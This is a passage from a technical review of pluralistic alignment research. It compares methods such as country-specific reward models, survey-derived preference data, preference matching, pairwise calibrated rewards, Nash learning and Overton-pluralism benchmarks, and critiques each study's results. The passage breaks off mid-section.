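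The next table shows how often the reward models predicted annotators' choices, averaged over the seven countries. "Distinctive choices" are those that the global model predicts incorrectly, so its accuracy on them is zero by definition. The researchers adapted two reward models, OpenAssistant and Tülu 3.

| Training | OpenAssistant, all choices | OpenAssistant, distinctive choices | Tülu 3, all choices |
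|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

With the small OpenAssistant model, the full method gained 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Before the settings were tuned, the gain for Mexico was nearly 7 points. Choosing comparisons by disagreement worked better than keeping a random subset of the same size. With the newer Tülu 3 model, the full method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and weighting alone gained less than 0.2 points.

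Weighting alone made the reward model worse at predicting distinctive choices than ordinary fine-tuning did. Oh and colleagues don't treat a high score on these choices as enough, because it can come with poor overall accuracy, as it did with filtering alone. They want the model to keep globally shared values while learning milder local differences. The resulting model is a deliberate compromise with the global one, so it would not satisfy someone who wants a faithful copy of a country's preferences.

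The adapted OpenAssistant models' answers also moved closer to national survey answers, and average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. That average covers only four countries, chosen from those where the method had already done best. The score for Australia fell slightly.

### Turning survey answers into training data

Few countries have enough preference data for this kind of training. PRISM has nine annotators from India and one from Brazil. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, therefore generated comparisons from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They proceeded as follows:

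1. Select 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
2. Keep 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, namely those about how people ought to live or what goals are worth pursuing.
3. For each respondent and group of questions, give a language model the person's answers and demographic details. Ask it for five realistic requests for advice, each with a reply that the person should prefer and one that the person should reject.
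4. Have a language model expand both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

For example, one Zimbabwean respondent's answers led to a question about whether caring for elderly parents may come before military service. These steps would produce 410,000 comparisons, though Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000.

The generated data kept most of the differences in the survey. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from with 89.4% accuracy using the survey answers and 78.0% using the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance. The spread of respondents within each country also changed little. In a manual check of 50 comparisons, 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers. The generated data had occasional errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

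Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to tune a copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), using about 18,000 comparisons from that country. They tested the models on GLOBE's nine dimensions to avoid reusing the survey behind the training data. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward merit, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. A model's error is the average distance between its mean scores and its country's GLOBE scores.

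| Training for India | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 comparisons based on invented Indian personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 comparisons from PLURAL | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All the Indian comparisons from PLURAL | 0.943 | 27.7% |

India had the largest reduction in error and Japan the smallest, at 15.7%. Just naming the country in the prompt reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. The comparison with invented personas is good evidence that real survey answers add information about Indians that a language model does not supply on its own. Scores for gender egalitarianism hardly changed across the five countries. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may discourage less egalitarian answers.

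They also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The estimated probability that an evaluator picked the PLURAL model over the untuned model was 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. The result for Brazil was not significant. Against a model tuned on Community Alignment, the overall probability was 0.57, which was not significant, but the result for India was significant.

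The researchers picked the 36 prompts on which the models' automatic scores differed most, so the results don't show how often users would notice a difference. They also asked evaluators which answer was more typical of the country's values, so an evaluator could call an answer typically Japanese and still prefer the other one. At least one Japanese evaluator said that their own values differed from the national ones. Most of the Indian and Brazilian evaluators were men, and most were under 30.

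### Country models that resemble one another

Agarwal and colleagues found that their five models differed much less than the five countries do. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles was 0.494, while the average distance between two of the models was 0.089, or 18% as much. The five models began as identical copies, so training increased the distance between them from zero, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the result as post-training compressing diversity.

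The models all moved closer to their own countries, but much of that movement was probably in a shared direction. Training the Indian model reduced its error for India by 0.36. If another country's model is about 0.089 from the Indian model, its error for India must be at least 0.27 lower than the original model's. Training on that country's data would then have achieved at least three quarters of the Indian model's gain. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles would test this directly.

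Brazil is a harder test because it lies further from the global average, so a model gains less there by becoming less American in general. When Agarwal and colleagues tuned two Qwen models on the Brazilian data, the error fell by only 6% to 7%, though they had not adjusted the training settings for those models.

The amount of variety also depended on how they trained the models on the same data.

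| Training | Share of the variety between countries |
|---|---|
| DPO, one pass through the data | 18% |
| SFT on the preferred replies, one pass | 23% |
| SFT on the preferred replies, two passes | 30% |

The data therefore contain more national difference than DPO extracted. DPO may have extracted less because its built-in KL penalty, which SFT lacks, keeps every copy close to the same starting model. The amount of training also matters, and there is no result for a second pass of DPO.

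Training a separate model for each country also doesn't solve the problem of averaging within countries. Each PLURAL model was trained on the pooled preferences of 100 people who disagree with one another. The GLOBE test compares only national averages, so it can't detect a loss of variety within a country. It is also unclear whether countries are the right groups to use.

### Better alignment scores and flatter answers

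A single model can also serve many groups if it is trained to respond to a description of the person. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) used SFT to tune six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each prompt stated a respondent's country, region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status. Training used 20 people per country, and the tests used 80 others.

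Alignment measured how close a model's answers were, on average, to those of the people it was simulating. It rose in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity measured how much the answers of two personas from different countries differed on average, where 0 means that they always agree. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT | People |
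|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 3.9–10.0 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 39–42% | 48–58% | 50% |
| Different options used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

When the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data, diversity was still below 11 in every model, and in Gemma 2 it fell to 0.5. The flattening therefore didn't depend on American or Australian answers, though New Zealand's answers stayed in the data. It also happened without preference comparisons or a reward model, since all the training was supervised fine-tuning.

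Some of the loss comes from how the study measured diversity. As in Ziaei's study, the models always gave their most probable answer, which hides less common ones. Random sampling might have recovered some variety, though it recovered very little in Ziaei's survey-tuned models.

The human score of 37.9 also reflects variety both between and within countries. A model that gave every Nigerian the most common Nigerian answer and every Russian the most common Russian answer would score below 37.9, even though it preserved the difference between the two countries. But the models scored below 11 and used little more than one option per question, which suggests that they lost much of the difference between countries as well.

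Zhang, Xu and Zhang explain the pattern by saying that the models default to majority answers or, on graded scales, to a cautious middle option, but their own example doesn't quite fit. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "not very much". When more than half of people choose one option, it is always the closest to their answers on average, so the models would have scored higher by choosing "somewhat". The small training sample may be a better explanation.

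They also warn that fine-tuning harms minorities, citing the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. For Qwen 2.5, alignment with that group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But alignment with the group rose in three of the six models after training on all 14 countries. It fell in all six only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang, Xu and Zhang suspect that flattening has a structural cause. Neural networks tend to learn low-rank solutions, in which their internal activity varies along only a few independent directions. Under this hypothesis, pretraining has already used most of the available directions, so fine-tuning has to fit all cultures into the few that remain and keeps only the dominant patterns.

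As evidence, the researchers listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every survey question and combined the lists. In most settings, the tuned models used less than 10% of the neurons on the original list. The number of newly used neurons was less than half the size of the original list for most models, and a quarter for Qwen 2.5.

The researchers say this is not a rigorous causal test, and it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The number of active neurons is not the same as rank, because a thousand neurons that always rise and fall together vary in only one direction. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a model that has learned to give everyone the same answer has fewer distinctions to compute and may therefore use fewer neurons.

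A simpler explanation, which doesn't assume that the models lack capacity, is that a short persona leaves much of a person's opinion uncertain. The most common answer is therefore often the best single guess, and the tests recorded only each model's best guess.

The results from PLURAL also fit poorly with a fixed limit on capacity. Agarwal and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of added weights that restrict changes to the model to a low rank (16 in the DPO runs). A second pass of SFT still increased the variety between countries from 23% to 30%. But each adapter learned only one country, so the comparison doesn't rule out a bottleneck when one model has to learn 14. To test for a bottleneck, researchers could fine-tune the same model on the same answers with adapters of increasing rank, sample its answers at random, and see whether the differences between countries return.

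## Training one model to keep a distribution of views

Developers often don't know which groups their annotators or users belong to. They can still change the training objective so that a model gives several answers in certain proportions, but they have to decide which proportions are right. In the earlier example of three replies to the bereaved parent, A describes heaven, B says that the grandfather's life has ended, and C says that he is at peace. Of the annotators, 55% rank them B, C, A and 45% rank them C, A, B. The table shows how much the choice of proportions matters by listing how often a perfectly trained model would give each reply under five rules.

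| Method | What it aims for | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a KL penalty | The highest reward | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Preference matching | The probabilities that the reward model implies | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Pairwise calibration | The annotators' division on every pair | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Nash learning | A mixture that no rival beats more than half the time | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Population-proportional alignment | The share of people who rank each reply first | 0% | 55% | 45% |

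Two other methods, Spectrum Tuning and stance-distribution matching, take their proportions from example answers or from the developer, so the annotators' rankings alone do not determine the methods' output.

### Preference matching

The KL penalty ties a model to its starting point, including any slant it had there. Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement that would make the trained model's probabilities equal those implied by the reward model, namely π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Z, where Z makes them add up to 1. They derived it as follows:

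1. Suppose training maximises Σ π(y) [r(y) + R(π(y))], where R is an unknown function. At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must have the same value for every answer.
2. The desired probabilities mean that r = log π + log Z. Substituting this gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + a constant.
3. The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.
4. Neither constant affects which distribution is best, so only −log π matters.

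The new objective is therefore the average reward plus the entropy of the model's answers, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is higher when the probability is more spread out. If 55% of annotators prefer the secular consolation to the religious one, the model gives the secular one 55% of the time, regardless of how often the starting model gave it.

The method needs only ordinary comparisons, as long as developers haven't reduced them to majority votes. But it matches the reward model rather than the annotators. In the table, A comes up 12% of the time although nobody ranks it first, because one score per reply cannot represent both that annotators are narrowly divided between B and C and that they all prefer C to A.

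The formula also applies to exact strings of text. If a secular consolation can be worded in twice as many ways as a religious one, and every wording has the same reward, the model will produce secular consolations twice as often as religious ones. Nonsense is a bigger problem, because the vast majority of possible strings are meaningless and the reward model has not learned to score them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, the model had trouble writing natural sentences, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

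They solve this by using the entropy term only for responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keeping the KL penalty for the rest. With this version, the mismatch between the trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 would be a perfect match.

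The same Llama experiment had side effects that are harder to explain. The average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens (pieces of text). The method is meant to encourage variety, but the reported entropy of the outputs, a measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even as they matched the reward model more closely. Nobody checked whether the answers expressed a wider range of views.

### Pairwise calibration

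A single reward model can record that annotators split 55–45 on a pair, but not which opinions go together. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace it with a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers,

total weight of the reward functions that prefer y to z = share of annotators who prefer y to z.

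Two reward functions are enough for the example of the bereaved parent. One ranks the replies B, C, A, with a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks them C, A, B, with a weight of 0.45. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward function and picks one at random for each request. Strictly speaking, this is a mixture of models rather than one model, but it does not require sorting users or annotators into groups.

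The method needs several people to judge the same pair, but it doesn't need a record of who made each choice. HH and PRISM are unsuitable because they have one annotator per prompt, while the shared prompts in Community Alignment could work.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known percentages. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε can bring the average squared error down to ε. Their practical method builds the set one reward model at a time:

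1. Fit a reward model to the percentages of annotators who preferred each answer.
2. Calculate where the current set still gives the wrong percentages.
3. Fit another reward model to those errors.
4. Adjust all the weights, and repeat until the error stops falling.

The researchers built sets of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from other models. Sets of two to four reward models were already better calibrated on new prompts than any single reward function could be, and the gains levelled off at about six. But the comparison favours the new method because it treats a single reward function as putting all its weight on the majority's answer. A standard reward model also implies a percentage split between the two answers in each pair, but the researchers did not compare against those percentages.

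They also did not train the language models. They tested whether the reward models had different preferences by having each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. On MultiPref, one of the human datasets, the correlations between rankings ran from −0.33 to 0.69, so some of the reward models disagreed substantially, but this does not establish whether they represent recognisable points of view.

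A calibrated set could include an extreme reward function, such as one that favours telling the children that their grandfather is being punished. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak on contested questions because it defines an outlier relative to the lowest rate of disagreement that any reward function can achieve. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best reward function by this measure would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator about 37% of the time. If an outlier had to disagree three times as often, no reward function could qualify, because the threshold would be above 100%.

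### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback does without reward scores. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a distribution of answers, draw one answer each, and ask a random person which is better. The objective is

max over π, min over π′, of Σ π(y) π′(z) P(y ≻ z),

where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The solution is a distribution that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it is the same as a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that chooses among options by chance, provided that people who are indifferent pick either answer equally often.

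The mixture appears when majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example where red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red by two votes to one. If a player always picks the same colour, the opponent can pick the one that beats it and win two thirds of the time. If the player picks each colour a third of the time, any colour the opponent picks wins two thirds of its comparisons with one of the other colours, a third with the other and half with itself. That averages to a half, so no opponent gains an advantage.

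Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. The copy trained with RLHF gave the same colour every time, green in that run. The copy trained with a form of Nash learning gave each colour about 33% of the time.

When preferences don't form a cycle, the variety disappears. When three of five simulated people ranked blue first, the Nash-trained copy gave blue nearly every time. For the bereaved parent, the Nash solution is also to give B every time, because B beats each of the other two answers by 55% to 45%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that with two answers, even the barest majority is enough for both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty to give the minority's answer zero probability.

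Nash learning protects majority rule. Adding green to a choice between red and blue changed the RLHF model's answer from blue to red, while the Nash-trained model kept answering blue. The method is useful for a developer who objects to the Borda rule's compromises, but not for one who wants to preserve minority views.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. The simplest way would be to pick a person at random and give that person's favourite. But pairwise percentages don't always reveal favourites. If half the annotators rank the replies A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them C, A, B and half rank them B, A, C. C is nobody's favourite in the first case, but it is the favourite of half the annotators in the second.

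The percentages do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an answer first must prefer it to each of its rivals, so the share of such people cannot exceed

u(y) = the smallest share of people who prefer y to any one rival.

The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit. In the original example, u is 0 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, which happen to be the true shares. In the two populations where every pair splits evenly, u is 0.5 for every reply, so the model gives each one a third of the time. In the first of those populations, a third of parents would get a reply that nobody ranks first, and each favourite would get only two thirds of its proper share. With M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise percentages can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its proper share in every population.

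The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying. If all of B's supporters pretended to prefer A to C, A would look like a possible favourite, and B's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Under the Borda rule, the same lie could make B win.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule, which gives all the probability to an answer that beats every rival instead of dividing it among answers. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that concentrates the model on answers with a high u. The next table shows results with that setting at zero, its most proportional value. The win rate is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The share ratio is how often the model gives an answer divided by the share of people who rank it first, and the table shows the lowest ratio for any answer or group.

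| Test | Win rate, standard method | Win rate, proportional | Share ratio, standard method | Share ratio, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films, ranked by 1,297 people | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 colours, simulated people | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise, judged by GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Writing style, judged by GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

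The standard method was RLHF in the film test and DPO in the others, which used the small language model Qwen2.5-3B. The trade-off is clear in the film test, which used rankings from real people. The language-model results are much weaker. With colours, at least one group's favourite still came up less than a tenth as often as it should have. In the test of expertise, the gain was negligible. Kim and colleagues attribute the less pronounced trade-off in the last two tests to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications, and they call their findings initial evidence.

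### Spectrum Tuning

Developers can also train without rewards. Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model to predict answers from many different sources, such as people with different preferences. Each prompt describes the source or includes some of its earlier answers. As in SFT on several examples per prompt, a model does best by giving each answer as often as the source does. This requires data in which the answers vary.

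Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on data sources kept out of training. In 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, the tuned models gave real answers a higher typical probability than their base models did, and they tied in the other. Accuracy was unchanged in ten comparisons, better in three and worse in two. On free-text tasks, the tuned models matched their base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one.

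The method therefore mostly preserves an ability that base models already have and that ordinary post-training tends to weaken. Models tuned with it were the best calibrated in 9 of 15 comparisons, meaning their stated probabilities most closely matched how often answers actually occurred. Ordinary post-training made calibration worse in all 10 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. These tests measure how well a model follows a given source, but they don't determine what it should tell a parent who has given no background.

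### Stance-distribution matching

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the default proportions directly. Let p(s) be the share of a model's replies that express perspective s, and q(s) the share that the developer wants. Their objective adds a second penalty to the usual one:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) × KL(p ‖ q).

A smaller η enforces the target more strictly. The optimum follows in four steps:

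1. Let π* be the best model under ordinary RLHF. The first two terms equal a constant minus (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*), as in the earlier derivation.
2. This divergence splits into two parts. One is KL(p ‖ p*), which compares how often the two models express each perspective. The other compares which replies they give within each perspective.
3. The new penalty depends only on p, so changing the replies within a perspective can't reduce it. The second part is therefore lowest, at zero, when the new model keeps the same relative frequencies within each perspective as π*.
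4. Minimising what remains gives p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, where a = β / (β + η).

The optimum thus reweights whole perspectives, while the reward determines which replies are favored within each one. As β grows, the religious replies concentrate on the best religious consolation and the secular replies on the best secular one.

Suppose the annotators favor the secular reply 55–45, the starting model gives each consolation half the time, the target is 50–50 and η is 1. Ordinary RLHF would produce the secular reply 88% of the time at β = 10 and practically every time at β = 1,000. The new objective would produce it about 55% of the time at both values. With a looser penalty (η = 10), that share would rise to 88% at β = 1,000, so the choice of η matters a great deal.

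This partly separates unwanted answers from minority views. If annotators rate the reply about punishment below other religious consolations, strong optimisation removes that reply but keeps the religious perspective. If both kinds of religious reply have the same low reward, the developer would have to classify the punishment reply as a separate perspective and give it almost no weight. Because the target applies to perspectives, adding paraphrases of a reply does not by itself increase its perspective's share, unlike in preference matching.

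The method needs a reward model, a target and a judge that can recognise perspectives. Dierking and colleagues used a GPT model to decide which prompts involved a given value and to rate each reply from 1 to 7 on that value. They compared the target with the ratings pooled across all relevant prompts, since estimating the proportions for each prompt would take many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by giving bereaved parents only secular answers, as long as it gave religious answers to enough other questions. The proof above does not cover this pooled version.

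The team has tried it in only two runs, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 467 training questions from CDEval. In each run, a reward model favoured one side of one Hofstede dimension, and the target applied to another. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for power distance and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism. The model's preference for the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second.

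These results are encouraging, but the runs did not test the hardest case, in which the reward favours one side of the value the developer wants to keep balanced. The results compare each model with its starting point, not with a copy trained without the new penalty, and the same judge guided training and measured success. In the individualism run, most of the improvement came from a fall in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%, because the target gave neutrality no weight. When the user is a grieving parent, such a target could penalise the compromise reply that most families would accept. The researchers also leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

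### A test on moral reasoning

All these methods assume that good answers to questions of value vary enough for the variety to be worth preserving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues expected to confirm this in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), but did not. They compared FlowRL, which trains a model to give answers with probabilities proportional to e^(βr), with four reinforcement learning methods that maximise reward. When β = 1, FlowRL has the same target as preference matching.

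The test used *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 human-written criteria for good reasoning. It also used a companion set in which the model must reason within a named ethical theory. An answer's reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria it met, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. A small model trained to imitate GPT-5's judgements scored the answers. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main set but only 69% on the companion set.

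| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, main set | Llama 3.1 8B, main set | Qwen2.5-7B, ethical theories | Llama 3.1 8B, ethical theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL (matches a distribution) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

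DAPO, a reward maximiser, did best throughout. But FlowRL beat two of the other maximisers in every column, and the maximisers differed more from one another than DAPO did from FlowRL. The results therefore don't show a general advantage for maximising reward.

The researchers say this is because good moral answers resemble one another. They mapped 500 high-scoring responses per question by meaning and found one tight cluster for each moral question they displayed, but several clusters for mathematics problems. In one example, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. All six answers, two from each of three methods including FlowRL, recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

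That agreement may come from the scoring, because criteria that reward weighing everyone's interests favour a balanced template that can satisfy them for many dilemmas. The map is also weak evidence about values, because answers that reach opposite conclusions can use much the same words, while two solutions to a mathematics problem may share few. Most importantly, the benchmark scores each answer separately, even when it averages over eight of them, so covering several defensible views across its answers doesn't raise a model's score.

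*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper with the same design, draws a more careful conclusion. It reports that reward maximisers matched or outperformed distribution matching, but says this does not make diversity unimportant. It advises developers to check whether their reward has several separate peaks before adopting a method to preserve them. The reward for consoling a bereaved family might well have such peaks if both devout and secular people scored the responses, but this experiment did not test questions of that kind.

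### What one person receives

Even a perfectly matched distribution may serve individuals badly. In the earlier example, 90% of families want a secular consolation and 10% want a religious one. A model that always gives the secular reply satisfies 90 families in 100, but one that matches the 90–10 split satisfies only 82, because nine secular families get a religious reply and nine of the ten religious families still get a secular one.

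This holds beyond the example because the average utility of a random mixture is a weighted average of the utilities of its replies, so it can't exceed that of the best single reply. In the earlier case, where the larger group liked the compromise C almost as much as B, always giving C would yield an average utility of 0.945, compared with 0.73 for giving B 55% of the time and C 45% of the time. The case for matching therefore has to rest on something other than average satisfaction.

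One argument is fairness, because a lottery gives every group some chance of getting its preferred answer. Another is stability. Kim and colleagues note that under a winner-take-all rule, a tiny shift in opinion around 50% can reverse the model's answer for everybody, whereas a proportional model would barely change. A single default repeated across many conversations could also make people's ideas more alike. Halpern and colleagues say that random draws maintain diversity across a population and recommend them especially for creative work.

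These reasons are little help to the religious parent who gets the secular reply, or to a parent who asks again the next day and gets the opposite one. An exactly proportional model would also give the cruel reply about punishment as often as annotators preferred it. Halpern and colleagues themselves suggest that on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer or even a refusal may be safer than matching the population's views.

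For personal advice, the reward models that Halpern and colleagues train could be useful without a lottery. A system could choose the model that best fits a preference the parent has stated, or show the parent replies from several models at once.

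## Showing the user several views

A model that shows a parent both a religious and a secular consolation doesn't have to guess which one the family wants or choose one at random. It can combine the views in one answer, an approach called Overton pluralism, or offer several complete answers and let the parent pick.

### Several views in one long answer

Post-trained models may already show users several views to some extent. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that a tuned model puts into one answer the views that a base model would spread over many. They drew five answers per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, answers averaged 37 words from the base model and 412 from the chat model. The chat model's five answers were also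 more alike, and the share of word stems that two answers had in common was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model.

Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side, while most of the chat model's answers presented both. They also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. When a base answer contained information missing from the chat model's answer, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer unhelpful. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from better quality control and from gathering information into single answers.

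Suppose a base model, asked five times to console the bereaved parent, gives three secular answers and two religious ones, while the tuned model gives five answers that each describe both views. The tuned model's answers vary less, yet every parent now sees both views. The low variety between samples that Karouzos and colleagues measured therefore doesn't prove that views have disappeared.

This defence fails where a model has to pick one answer, as in a survey question, a product recommendation or a choice between two actions. Models do not always balance their everyday advice either; Zhang and colleagues found a secular slant in English answers. The label "both" also does not capture how much emphasis each view gets, or any third view, such as the belief that the grandfather stays nearby as an ancestor. GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, so it may have undervalued the same views that Llama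 2 Chat left out.

When Lake and colleagues put three example answers in the base model's prompt, its answers grew to 203 words and became more consistent without further training, so averaging preferences isn't necessary to produce longer, more uniform answers. Preference training could still have the same effect. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may steer models towards covering several views if users like such answers. An answer that acknowledges both camps could also earn a high Borda score, as a bland compromise can.

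### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage with a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were on politics and 45 came from PRISM, including "Is there life after death?" Each person answered three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' answers represented their perspective.

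Software then grouped the people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, so

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found.

A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

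| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (lowest) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Viewpoints that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The last row shows that an answer that satisfied only the largest group would beat seven of the eight models on the weighted score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people with the same view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, which makes it harder for a large group's average to reach 4. People may also rate an even-handed answer lower if their view gets only one sentence among several.

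The unweighted scores probably make coverage look worse than it is, because missing one person's opinion lowers them as much as missing the majority's. About 60 people answered each question, and on gay conversion therapy the software found 13 viewpoints among them. Each additional viewpoint a model covered on that question, from the third to the fifth, added only about 0.016 to its weighted coverage, which is the weight of one person. The study also measures only American opinion, so a high score on the question about life after death would not mean that an answer represents Indonesians.

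Human studies are expensive, so the team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's predictions gives a correlation of only about 0.26, largely because Gemini placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people placed it seventh. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports a related weakness, that language models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains.

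### Combining several models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a way to widen a model's answers without retraining it:

1. Fine-tune six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media.
2. Have each of these "community models" comment on the user's question.
3. Give the question and all six comments to a large main model, and ask it to respond with their help.

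The same parts can also support the other kinds of pluralism. For steerable pluralism, the main model selects the comment that best fits a requested perspective and bases its answer on it. For distributional pluralism, the main model computes its answer probabilities separately for each comment, then averages them, weighted by each community's share of the population.

The coverage test paired everyday situations with lists of relevant values, and a language-inference model checked which values each answer expressed. For the paper's two main models, coverage was 28% and 50% higher than with the best alternative. But the answers still expressed only 15% of the listed values with Llama 2 13B and 29% with ChatGPT. Only about half of the community models' comments showed up in the final answer at all.

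Developers can add a model for a community that the system lacks. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture brought simulated survey answers for Nigeria and Kenya about 7% closer to the real ones. But a single model represents a whole continent only crudely, and each extra community model adds computation to every answer.

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, repeated the coverage test on 1,649 health-related situations, such as refusing a vaccination. For all eight tuned models, simply asking for diverse views in the prompt worked better than Modular Pluralism. Average coverage was 30% with such a prompt, 26% with no special instruction and 20% with Modular Pluralism. Human judges and GPT-4 also favoured prompting in direct comparisons. (Modular Pluralism did beat prompting for two of the eight untuned versions.)

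This is probably because community models trained on news and social media contributed little useful information about health. When a user asked about donating a kidney despite having only one, the prompted model mentioned cultural and religious beliefs, while Modular Pluralism mostly recommended seeking professional advice. Summarising six uninformative comments can evidently make an answer narrower than one the main model could give from its own knowledge.

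### Training one model to list views

A single model can also learn to cover several views unprompted. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, start from situations with at least five reference perspectives each, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. Training has four steps:

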